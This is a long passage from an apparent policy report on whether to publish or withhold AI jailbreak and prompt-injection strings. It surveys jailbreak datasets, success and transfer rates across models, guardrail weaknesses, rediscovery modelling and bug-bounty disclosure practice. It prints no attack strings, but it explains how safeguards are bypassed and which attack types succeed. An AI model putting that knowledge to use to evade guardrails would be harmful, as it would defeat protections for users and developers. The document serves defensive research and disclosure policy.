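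These figures make many of the jailbreaks look more dangerous than they were, because the forbidden questions included requests for legal opinions and political campaign material, which GPT-3.5 usually answered without a jailbreak. The effect was much clearer for questions about illegal activity, where jailbreaks raised the success rate from 5.3% to 51.7%.

The count of 1,405 may also overstate the number of reusable jailbreaks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) found that only about a third of a larger set of 2,674 JailbreakHub entries were general-purpose jailbreaks. Many of the others were long role-play stories written to get explicit content, and a user could not combine them with a different harmful request.

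### From forum posts to lists and tools

JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, collected jailbreak prompts that were ready to reuse. Anyone could upload one, and the site published it after a brief check. Users voted on whether it worked, and the site listed the most popular prompts first. The prompts had a marked gap for the harmful request, so a visitor only had to fill it in and paste the prompt into a chatbot.

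The strings were still available after the site was gone. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 snapshots of it from the Internet Archive and extracted 76 different jailbreaks, which confirms that publication is hard to reverse in practice.

The snapshots record votes but not how many visitors used the prompts, so Piet and colleagues simulated that use. They assumed that novices choose jailbreaks in proportion to the votes each has received, while experienced users choose those whose votes are rising fastest. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in their dataset come from this simulation. The assumptions are reasonable, but the resulting pattern of use is inferred.

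Sorting attack strings by target is easier to document. FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website, required users to name the model each uploaded prompt was for, and Shen and colleagues found that 90% of its jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) gives an example of a public jailbreak, which is stored on GitHub in a file named after Google.

A few large lists may hold most of the published strings. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories*, a 2025 study of ordinary prompts, surveyed 92 repositories and found that eight of them held 91% of the prompts. Attack strings may not follow exactly the same pattern, but if they do, adding a string to one popular list would spread it further than many forum posts would.

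Researchers have used published strings in their tests. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) used ten of JailbreakChat's most popular prompts as a baseline for judging newer attacks. Some attackers' tools also contain ready-made strings. In November 2025, Google described a publicly available program for controlling hacked computers that contains prompts meant to fool AI-based security software. Attackers had used the program in real operations.

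In laboratory tests, automatic rewording can make a jailbreak prompt more effective against an updated model. The JailbreakHub prompts had an average success rate of 67.1% on the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but 10.3% on the November version. The November version refused even simple sums when they were accompanied by one of the old jailbreaks, so Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard against the prompts themselves. The best prompt still worked 47.7% of the time, and software that altered a tenth of its words raised this to 85.7%. The families of similar prompts show that people also varied strings outside the laboratory, but the wording alone does not show whether they used software.

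### Old attacks on new models

Published attacks generally work less well on newer models. *JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they succeeded less often on the newer ones, most clearly within the same series. Exact strings copied from an old list would probably do no better than these methods, because a method can produce new strings for each test.

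*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports results for much more recent systems, counting an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judges ruled it harmful. One group of attacks applied a preset change to each request, whatever the model replied. These attacks, the closest of those tested to pasting a string from a list, almost never worked on either model. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies or relied on persuasion accounted for 97% of the successes against Fable 5 and 94% against Opus 4.8.

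A newer version isn't always safer, however. A single attempt at persuasion, with no feedback from the model, succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 but 7.63% of the time against Fable 5.1. Somebody with a list of old strings therefore has a reason to retry them after each release. If Kuszmar is correct, Claude remained vulnerable to prompts he had already reported. Even when the average success rate is low, a string that still works may be dangerous.

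These tests measure whether old attacks still work, not how often people try them. Developers could count attempts by searching their logs for known strings, but outsiders depend on what developers choose to report.

### Why one string can work on several systems

Jailbreaks had worked on several companies' models before the ones in CERT/CC's April 2025 note. Shen and colleagues measured this kind of transfer by trying their 55 selected prompts, which people had written for ChatGPT, on six models. The table gives the percentage of forbidden questions each model answered.

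| Model | Asked directly | With an average jailbreak | With the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 44.2 | 68.5 | 99.9 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8 | 55.5 | 91.0 |
| ChatGLM (ZhipuAI) | 59.7 | 68.1 | 97.3 |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 85.7 | 87.0 | 93.9 |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 47.7 | 65.6 | 95.0 |

The best jailbreaks transferred well, though the best one was not necessarily the same for every model. An average jailbreak transferred much less reliably. On PaLM 2, it raised the overall success rate by less than three percentage points, with an increase from 12.7% to 49.3% for illegal activity but a drop from 98.7% to 72.3% for political lobbying. Shen and colleagues found that some jailbreaks were so badly designed that they made a model refuse questions it would otherwise have answered.

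Attack strings probably transfer between models partly because developers train them on much of the same web text. Different models may therefore represent a request internally in similar ways, so a string that disguises the request from one model may disguise it from another. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) attributes transfer to these similar representations.

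Many products also run on the same base model. A company that builds a chatbot on another company's model inherits that model's weaknesses unless it adds safeguards that cover them. Customers may not know which model the chatbot uses. In February 2026, Google reported that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as a custom AI for hacking, ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini.

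Guardrails can also share an origin, because their builders often train them on the same public examples and some start from an existing guardrail. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) reports that InjecGuard builds on an earlier guardrail, PromptGuard, but is more robust. A derived guardrail therefore need not keep every weakness of the original. Security researchers also found in 2025 that strings from a prepared list could change guardrails' verdicts.

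An attack string can fail on another model for reasons unrelated to safeguards. *JailMeter* found that smaller models sometimes resisted complicated jailbreaks because they could not follow the instructions and gave confused or irrelevant answers. A published string may therefore become more useful to an attacker when a developer replaces a small model with a more capable one, unless the safeguards improve too.

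### How defenders use the same collections

Defenders use public collections to train detectors, compare guardrails and test models. Piet and colleagues combined their jailbreaks with 19,650 harmless prompts and trained a detector on the first month of data. At first it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%, because the jailbreaks in circulation had changed.

They then retrained the detector every week, using its own classifications of new prompts as labels so nobody had to label them by hand. Retraining cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 1,000. The result is encouraging for stopping copied strings, but the simulation drew its 3,000 jailbreaks from only 76 originals, so the detector saw many of the same strings repeatedly with different harmful requests attached. The researchers also assumed that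 attackers would not change their prompts to evade the detector.

A shared set of attacks also lets people compare guardrails fairly. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* tested several detectors on a range of known jailbreaks and found large differences. OpenAI's o3, a general model used as a detector, generally missed the fewest. GradSafe, a specialised detector, did poorly in nearly half the cases because it depends on questions and answers being in a particular format. A company choosing a guardrail would struggle to learn about these differences from the sellers' descriptions.

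Researchers also draw test material from outside public collections. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, the British and American government institutes, and published papers. Most came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Each jailbreak was a template that the researchers could apply to new questions without help from a language model, which made the tests easy to repeat. If the templates leaked, attackers could reuse them just as easily.

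When researchers publish a collection of attack strings for defenders, attackers can use it too. Shen and colleagues released their dataset, JailbreakHub, and planned to update it twice a year. They notified OpenAI and four other organisations of their findings, but only LMSYS had acknowledged the report when they submitted the paper. In a survey of attacks, *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models*, Xia, Sun and colleagues (2025) called JailbreakHub the largest collection of jailbreaks found in the wild and relied on it instead of surveying such prompts again.

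Piet and colleagues defended publishing their dataset partly by arguing that its techniques were already public. That is a fair argument for any single dataset, since an attacker could have found the strings elsewhere. But each new copy makes the strings easier to find, and a cleaned dataset saves an attacker from having to filter out the many prompts in forum posts that never worked.

### Evidence of copying and evidence of harm

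The best direct evidence that malicious users copy published strings comes from Google, which can see what people type into Gemini. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, the company observed a handful of cases during 2024 in which attackers, including government-backed hackers, pasted public jailbreaks into Gemini and added short instructions of their own, such as a request for ransomware.

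None of these attempts got past Gemini's safeguards. One group used a public jailbreak to ask for a program that could overwhelm a website with traffic. When Gemini refused, the group abandoned the session and did not try again.

Google's later reports describe more serious activity, but the link to published strings is weaker:

| Case | Had somebody published the text? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
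| Hackers paste jailbreaks into Gemini (2024) | Yes | Gemini refused the malicious requests |
| A public hacking program carries prompts aimed at AI security software (2025) | Yes, as part of the program | Attackers used the program, but whether the prompts made a difference is unclear |
| Criminals get chatbots to display malicious instructions to Mac users (from December 2025) | Unknown | The bypass worked, and the campaign spread software that steals personal data |
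| Android malware carries a prompt written to get past a model's safety filters (2026) | Unknown | The malware can use Gemini to operate a victim's phone |

The Mac case shows that a bypass contributed to real crime, but not that the criminals copied it. The clearest case of someone successfully copying a published attack is still the recruitment bot of September 2022, where the harm was little more than embarrassment. The Russian cybercriminals whom Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention may have copied, written or bought their jailbreaks.

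The evidence that enthusiasts copied published attack strings is strong, at least for 2023. The evidence that malicious users did so is moderate, because Google saw the copying directly but reported few cases and had an interest in showing that its safeguards held. The evidence that copying caused serious harm is weak. In May 2026, Google still said that attackers had made no breakthrough in bypassing the core security of leading models, but it cannot tell from observing Gemini what people do with models they have downloaded and run privately.

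Research on criminals' own discussions also suggests that jailbreaks have had a limited effect. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They concluded that people had overstated the role of jailbroken models as hacking instructors and that guardrails were having a real effect. Unskilled offenders got little from AI coding tools because they already had ready-made scripts. Because they are used to copying scripts, they would probably copy a jailbreak too, but it would often give them nothing they needed. The study did not cover organised crime groups or government hackers, and it has little bearing on rare dangers such as weapons advice.

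Copied strings probably account for only a small part of the harmful answers that chatbots give. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, gathered 2.2 million conversations and counted a jailbreak as successful if software rated both the user's words and the model's answer as toxic. Conversations with successful jailbreaks were only slightly longer than ordinary ones. If most of them had started with a pasted jailbreak hundreds of words long, the difference should have been much larger. Similarly, Piet and colleagues checked 1,200 real user prompts that had drawn toxic answers from a test model and found that only 54 were jailbreaks.

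Toxicity is a poor measure of danger because software may rate a calm explanation of how to make a poison as harmless, but it can still show trends in ordinary use. Creo and colleagues found that users' messages stayed about as toxic over time, while the models' answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. They attributed the drop to model updates.

They also found that users' jailbreak attempts were no more complex than normal conversation, and they suspected that most people cannot write anything more sophisticated. They called this balance fragile because researchers might develop jailbreaks well beyond what ordinary users could write, and those users could then copy them. If they are right, past experience with forum jailbreaks is a poor guide to the risk of publishing an expert's string, especially one that works on a model much more capable than those of 2023.

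## Whether withholding a string gains time for a fix

Withholding an attack string is meant to give the developer time to fix the bypass before anyone else discovers it. The delay helps only if the developer can make a lasting fix and other people are slow to find the same bypass. Developers have published a few figures on fixes, but there seem to be none on how often people rediscover AI bypasses, so the best available evidence on rediscovery comes from ordinary software.

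### Three ways to fix a bypass

The quickest response is to block the reported string. A developer can add it to a guardrail within hours, which stops anyone who pastes an exact copy. The block fails once somebody rewords the string enough that the guardrail no longer detects it. Rewording an ordinary sentence may take minutes, while replacing an odd token sequence may require a new search. A finder waiting only for this kind of fix should therefore need to wait days, not months.

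A developer can also train a classifier on many examples of the technique. This protects against most of the strings the technique can produce, including ones nobody has written yet. It takes longer because the developer has to gather or generate examples and check that the classifier doesn't block too many harmless requests.

A classifier also becomes less effective over time. The detector that Piet and colleagues trained only once missed far more jailbreaks nine months later. They explain that developers keep training their models against known jailbreaks, so the ones that still succeed look less and less like those the detector learned from. The change was slow enough for regular retraining to keep up, but the developer has to keep maintaining the fix.

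For prompt injection, a developer can instead limit what the system can do once an attack succeeds. Willison calls an agent a "lethal trifecta" if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Meta's "rule of two", as Poireault reports it, allows an agent only two of these in any session where no human approves its actions. Suppose a travel assistant reads hotel reviews and can see its owner's email, but can't send anything out. A hostile review, however worded, can't make it forward the email to an attacker.

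Because such a limit doesn't depend on recognising the attack, it can keep working until the developer gives the agent new powers. But Fogel, the researcher Poireault quotes, said that some attacks work against agents with only two of the three properties. Lists of approved commands have sometimes helped attackers, because the agent already had permission to run the commands the attackers needed. Limits on actions also don't stop a jailbreak that extracts weapons advice, because the answer itself is harmful.

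Withholding a string helps least with this last kind of fix. Redesigning a product can take months, and the developer may decide that the fix isn't worth losing features. If Bargury is right that nobody can fix prompt injection itself, limits are the only lasting remedy, and a business that runs an agent can often impose them as soon as it hears of the danger.

### What the 99% figure for Fable 5 covers

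After Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases. That result is little evidence of how well the classifier would block other techniques, and Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Anthropic did not say how many attempts it had made, or whether its testers had reworded their prompts to get past the new classifier. A determined attacker would reword prompts and try many times. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, however. Anthropic also monitors use after the fact, so 100 attempts might attract attention. It adds that the few answers that get through may be too vague to help an attacker.

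The figure also does not account for false positives. A classifier that blocked every request would score 100%, and Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the new one flags.

The fix for Amazon's technique was probably easy and low-stakes. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were likely to be harmless, as a safety margin, and it says the technique got past them only within this margin. When the new classifier blocks a request, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 4.8 had found the same software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, so the fix took very little away from an attacker. Researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is a useful outside opinion of the safeguards in general, but it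 doesn't show how a classifier would cope with a universal jailbreak.

A broader test gave a somewhat worse result. In early 2025, Anthropic's researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts to try out its Constitutional Classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*.

The speed of the Fable 5 fix may matter more than the percentage to someone deciding how long to withhold a string. Anthropic had the classifier ready within 18 days of the government's order. But Fable 5 was offline throughout, so nobody could have used the technique on it even if Amazon had posted the prompts. A developer that keeps its model running while it trains a classifier depends much more on the finder withholding the string.

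### A simple model of rediscovery

Suppose that other people find the same bypass at a steady average rate of r times a month, independently of one another. In any very short interval, the chance that somebody finds it is r multiplied by the length of the interval. Multiplying together the chances that nobody finds it in each successive interval gives the chance that it is still undiscovered after T months:

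exp(−rT)

The table applies this to waits of 1.5 months (about 45 days) and 3 months. Both rates are illustrative, not estimates.

| Rate (illustrative) | Average time until somebody finds it | Chance nobody has after 1.5 months | Chance nobody has after 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 per month | 10 months | 86% | 74% |
| r = 2 per month | 2 weeks | 5% | 0.2% |

A finder who stays silent for 45 days gets about 42 days of secrecy on average at the lower rate and about 14 at the higher rate. For the rest of the 45 days, somebody else already has the secret. Waiting three months instead would add about 36 days of secrecy at the lower rate, but less than one day at the higher rate.

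The model leaves out several factors. It measures time from the finder's discovery, although an attacker may have known of the bypass for months. It counts every rediscovery the same, whether the second person is a criminal or another researcher who also reports it privately. It also does not account for how widely the bypass spreads. If one other person has found it and told nobody, withholding the string still keeps it from thousands of people who could not have found it themselves.

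A steady rate isn't realistic either. People search hardest when a model is new. Amazon's report reached the US government three days after Fable 5's release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Pliny also claimed a jailbreak shortly after the launch, though Anthropic denied that it was a real one. Both cases suggest that r is highest in the first weeks, though neither is evidence that two people found the same technique. Searchers also learn from one another, so a hint on social media could suddenly raise the rate.

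The rate depends on how hard the bypass is to find, and keeping it secret doesn't make it harder to find. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a discoverability score of zero both to a technique that takes months of specialist work and to one that a trusted finder is keeping confidential. In this model the two could have very different rates. The first might stay secret for a year, while the second might be an obvious trick that somebody else will try next week.

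### How often people rediscover software flaws

Software researchers have measured rediscovery in two different ways. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered only if different parties had found it. For Chrome, they checked the duplicates by hand because Google's automatic testing software had generated many of them. People had rediscovered 340 of the flaws, or 12.7%.

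*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study from the research organisation RAND, analysed 207 exploits and their flaws from a private research group, covering 2002 to 2016. Other people independently found and made public 0.87% of the group's secret flaws over a typical 90 days, 5.7% over a year and 40% over all 14 years.

The table converts some of these results into the monthly rate that would produce them in the simple model.

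| Flaws | Share rediscovered | Equivalent r per month | Chance of 1.5 months without rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 6.9% in one month | 0.07 | 90% |
| Android | 13.9% in one month | 0.15 | 80% |
| RAND's private group | 0.87% in 90 days | 0.003 | Over 99% |

The illustrative rate of 0.1 is therefore close to what Herr and colleagues observed, at least in the first month. The Android figure is rough because the researchers knew only the month of each report.

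Much of the gap between the two studies comes from what they counted. Herr and colleagues looked at popular products that many people test for rewards, and they counted a flaw as rediscovered if any two people reported it. Ablon counted one only if someone outside the group found it and then made it public. Herr and colleagues disputed Ablon's RAND figure and thought the true rate was higher. Ablon warned that the results apply only to similar collections of flaws.

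Both methods can miss discoveries by criminals, who have no reason to report what they find. Herr and colleagues also note that people mostly stop reporting a flaw once a patch is available, and that some projects don't record duplicates. Two groups found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. The counts can also be too high, because some people submit the same flaw under several names to collect extra rewards.

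The Chrome data don't fit a steady rate. If people had kept rediscovering flaws as fast as they did in the first month, they would have found about 19% within three months, but they found only 9.5%. Patches probably explain part of the difference, because they end the reports. Another likely reason is that several people find the easy flaws at about the same time, while hardly anyone will ever rediscover the obscure ones. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium (the open-source project behind Chrome) and Firefox, measures how hard a flaw is to find by the probability that it will be rediscovered. By that reasoning, a bypass that nobody else has found after two months is more likely to be hard to find, and continuing to withhold the string may give more protection than the first month's rate suggests.

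Ablon's data look more like the model. An exponential curve fitted to how long flaws stayed unknown to the public gave an average of 6.9 years.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

Rediscovery matters less if attackers do little with a secret flaw and a lot with a public one. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) studied this using records from 11 million Windows computers running Symantec's security software. They took malicious files known to exploit particular flaws and searched earlier download records for the same files. If a file appeared before its flaw was publicly disclosed, attackers had been using the flaw as a zero-day.

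"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of data from 11 million computers, found 18 zero-days, flaws that attackers exploited before they were publicly disclosed. Eleven of them had not previously been identified as zero-days. Attackers had used the flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and in one case for 30 months. Fifteen of the 18 affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Of the other flaws that attackers exploited, 42% came under attack within 30 days of disclosure.

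These results only partly support withholding. Usually only a few attackers know about a secret flaw, so keeping it secret can protect most people. But those attackers' victims went unprotected for most of a year, partly because nobody had warned them.

Part of the enormous increase may come from a change of method, since Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards. Their sample also left out people without Symantec's software, who may have been less careful. The study can't separate the effect of news of a flaw from the effect of publishing a working exploit. For the four flaws where they knew when an exploit became public, this happened within a day of the disclosure.

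Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* (2021) looked at exploit code directly, using data from nearly 500 organisations and almost 60,000 flaws that became public between 2017 and 2020. Kenna sells software for managing such flaws and commissioned the Cyentia Institute to analyse the data. When exploit code appeared before the patch, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch came first. Organisations took longer to apply fixes, an average of 63 days instead of 53, and security companies were slower to produce signatures for detecting the attacks.

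A second comparison in the same report covered only flaws that attackers had exploited. Those with published exploit code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. Publishing the code can't be credited with the whole difference, because people write exploit code for flaws that are useful and easy to exploit, and attackers prefer the same ones. In about two-thirds of cases, attackers exploited flaws without public code. The comparison of early and late code is fairer, since all of those flaws had exploit code at some point, but people who publish before a patch may still choose unusual flaws.

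Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) reached a more balanced result in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. They compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws that finders had first reported privately. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the firms, especially when defenders had many other flaws to deal with. But the total number of attacks stayed about the same, because attackers also gave up sooner. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham took this as a sign that defenders had reacted faster, and they declined to conclude that limited disclosure was better.

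Kenna's evidence on how quickly organisations defend themselves is more direct, because Kenna measured how fast they applied fixes, while Mitra and Ransbotham inferred faster defence from when the attacks ended. But firms can also block an attack without installing a patch, which could explain both results. Both studies found that early publication leads to earlier attacks, but it remains unclear how many attacks it adds overall.

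Even releasing a patch can start attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure*, compared attacks on flaws that were secret, public but unpatched, and patched. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. When the patch was the first public sign of the flaw, attacks spiked and then gradually declined. Attackers can examine a patch to learn what it fixes, then attack customers who haven't installed it yet.

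### Why prompts may be different

Jailbreaks that use the same technique may not share a single sentence, whereas people who report the same software flaw have usually found the same mistake in the same code. There is practically no chance that someone else will independently write a particular 500-word jailbreak, but the chance that they will think of the idea behind it may be high. For a long string, a finder should therefore estimate r for the technique rather than for the exact wording.

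An attacker doesn't need that technique either, if another one works as well. Ablon noted that when flaws are plentiful, disclosing one may protect people only modestly, because many others remain. Withholding one bypass may likewise do little if a model has dozens of equally powerful jailbreaks, because attackers would have little trouble finding one they can use, even if each is hard to rediscover. The low rediscovery rates for software flaws would then make secrecy look more valuable than it is. Withholding a bypass helps most when it is much more powerful than anything else available.

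It isn't clear whether bypasses are easier to find than software flaws. Anthropic says software vulnerabilities are generally easier both to find and to patch. But Britain's AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5 quickly, which is a reason not to assume a low rate of discovery for bypasses.

The figures on attacks after disclosure probably overstate the danger for hosted models once a fix exists. Attackers have the most success within two years of a flaw becoming public, and less later as people patch or replace their systems, according to a government advisory quoted in *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024). Customers of a hosted chatbot don't have to install the fix themselves, so there is no such delay. Outsiders also can't take apart a new guardrail as they would a downloaded patch, though they may notice which requests have stopped working. But before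 a fix exists, a ready-to-paste prompt is at least as dangerous as exploit code.

Developers could replace much of this guesswork with data. Anthropic's weapons bounty pays only for novel jailbreaks, so the company already has to identify submissions that repeat earlier ones. If it and other developers published the number of duplicates and the time between reports, finders could estimate r for real jailbreaks without seeing the strings.

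### When AI agents do the searching

*Claudini* (2026) showed that AI agents can devise new ways to attack language models. This matters for secrecy because how quickly others rediscover a withheld string depends on how many people are searching and how fast each works.

Suppose ten groups are searching for a particular bypass, and each would take 100 months on average to find it. Their combined rate is r = 0.1 per month, and the bypass has an 86% chance of staying undiscovered for 45 days. If agents make every group ten times faster, r rises to 1 and the chance falls to 22%. If cheaper tools also double the number of groups, r reaches 2 and the chance is 5%. The median time to discovery falls from about seven months to three weeks, and then to ten days. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are illustrative, but they show how quickly a reasonable delay could become pointless.

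Developers can also use agents to make fixes faster. The chance of keeping the secret until the fix is ready depends only on r multiplied by T, so halving the time to make the fix offsets a doubling of r. Halving that time seems achievable for classifiers, which Anthropic already trains on artificial jailbreaks. It will be harder for prompt injection, where a lasting fix may mean redesigning the product.

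The case for withholding odd token sequences depends on the search for them being hard to run, so it also weakens as that search gets easier. Once an agent can run the search on request, a description of the method is almost as useful as the string.

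## Whether defenders and researchers need the exact string

Defenders can also use AI agents to rebuild an attack from a description, so they may not always need the original string. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had agents turn 30 published jailbreaks into working programs, which took 28 minutes each on average. For five of the jailbreaks, the agents' versions succeeded 66.5% of the time on average when the agents had only the paper, and 86.3% when they also had the original code. The average in the original papers was 77.0%.

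The code added only about five points for two of the simpler jailbreaks, but 49 points for a complicated one. Eight of the 30 jailbreaks had no official code, and the agents' versions of those averaged four or five points below the published success rates.

A defender who has only a public notice would probably do worse. Papers on jailbreaks often print their prompt templates, which are close to the exact string, and a careful notice would leave them out. How much this omission matters depends on what the defender wants to do.

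### The affected developer

The developer of the affected system needs the string most. It uses the string to reproduce the bypass, find out which safeguard failed and later check that the fix holds. A description is enough only for the initial decision on whether to take the report seriously. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty for AI models, asks finders to start with a summary and a list of affected models. Within three business days, it tells them whether the flaw is in scope and how much it might pay, and they then decide whether to send the full details.

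Even the exact string may not work every time. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran 2,679 successful prompt injections from a public competition. Many failed the second time on the same model, although for the Claude and GPT models at least half worked again. A developer who tries a reported string once and sees it fail may therefore close a valid report. Finders can help by saying how many of their attempts succeeded, on which model version and on what date.

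The best evidence of how much a single string helps a developer comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing very few of them. The researchers gave the defence one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations per strategy, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers trained a guardrail on these and harmless prompts.

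New attacks of the same kind then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, averaged over three models. Altered versions of each strategy, which the guardrail had not seen, succeeded less than 1/15 as often. The guardrail refused harmless prompts only slightly more often. Most of the benefit came from the variations. When the researchers trained the guardrail on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks still got through, compared with about 1.3% when they added the variations.

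Peng and colleagues showed that one string is very useful for training a guardrail, but they did not test whether a description would also work. They warned that the method is better suited to harms that build up over many small failures than to harms a single answer could cause. Normally, the guardrail can learn from a jailbreak only after it has succeeded. A finder's private report removes that problem by giving the developer the example before an attacker has used it.

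Later work has extended the idea. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that learned to block previously unseen jailbreaks completely after a median of two updates. *DARWIN* (2026) trained a guardrail continuously on attacks from a program that keeps generating new ones, and the guardrail caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe material across nine benchmarks. Developers who can generate their own attacks this well may depend less on finders' strings, though a benchmark can't show whether the guardrail would catch an expert's new bypass. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that Anthropic's safeguards use the Rapid Response method and that attackers can corrupt the guardrail's training data, so developers need to check the examples they accept.

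The developer can do this work just as well with a string received privately, provided that somebody reads the report. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that its researchers wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April and May 2026 and received no meaningful feedback. OpenAI thanked them and passed the findings to the teams responsible. The researchers are still withholding the findings to give both companies time.

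### Other developers

Another developer that has the string can find out in minutes whether its own model has the same weakness. If it has to reconstruct the attack from a description and the attack fails, it can't tell whether the model is safe or the reconstruction was poor.

A string that defeats the most resistant model is the one other developers most need to see, and also the most dangerous one to publish. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest to beat. When attacks that had beaten one model were rerun on the others, only 44 of those included had beaten Opus 4.5, but they worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5.

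Gray Swan, which ran the competition, shared the attacks according to who could use them:

- Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on models that anyone can download.
- The British and American government institutes received everything.
- The public received the test environment and 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model.

Gray Swan also offers to test models against the full set of 2,679 attacks on request.

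This arrangement keeps the strongest attacks private, but OpenAI would not automatically receive an attack on Claude Opus 4.5, even though that attack would probably work on OpenAI's models too. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would send it to both companies. Developers seem comfortable with this general kind of sharing. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its partners.

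Some researchers wait for developers to ask for the attacks. *REPRO* (2026), which describes an automated search for jailbreaks, says its researchers notified no developer before submitting the paper. They promise to send the attacks, along with the model versions, test dates and settings, to any developer whose model they tested. This is a generous offer, but a developer has to come across the paper to learn of it. The promise also doesn't cover companies whose models the researchers did not test, even if the same attacks work on those models.

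### Organisations that deploy a system

A description of the attack is enough for a business that only has to decide what its assistant may do. The exact string is useful if the business wants to test its own setup, since the same model may be safe with one set of tools and guardrails and vulnerable with another. But the business doesn't have to read the string if somebody else has built it into a test or a filter.

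0DIN sells products of this kind. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Feed*, subscribers get rules for detecting known jailbreaks, automated tests, and sample prompts with the models' responses. 0DIN also sells a filter that scores each incoming prompt. It trained the filter on thousands of attacks from its bounty programme, and customers can use it without seeing any of them.

The public gets much less. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* at one point listed 61 public reports and 601 hidden ones. A public entry has a short summary with the severity, the class and usually a score. It leaves out the prompt, but many summaries describe the technique in enough detail for an experienced reader to write one. 0DIN advertises "hundreds of days of early access" to paying customers.

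Under 0DIN's October 2026 terms, the affected developer gets an overview and can ask for the full report. The public has to wait until 0DIN decides, at its sole discretion, that a model flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models.

Early access helps customers defend themselves, and selling it presumably helps fund the bounties, which range from $500 to $15,000. But the sales also give 0DIN a financial reason not to hurry publication, and a charity that runs a chatbot and can't afford a subscription has to wait until then. Each sale also gives more people access to working prompts. 0DIN's description of the feed lists protections for customers' accounts, such as two-step login, but does not mention vetting the customers.

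Giving someone an automated test may also give them the attack string. 0DIN reserves sample prompts for paying customers but lets free users download packs of automated tests. A test has to send the attack to the user's model, so the user could presumably read it in the model's logs. Of these products, only a filter can work without showing the customer an attack.

### Researchers checking a result

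Other researchers have the strongest claim to the exact string, because they can't rerun an experiment without its inputs. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, March 2026) used an automated attacker on three leading models and obtained jailbreaks in 4 of 15 conversations. It withholds the attack prompts but offers them to researchers who ask. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify any developer, reasoning that the techniques were already well known and the tests had revealed no new technical flaw.

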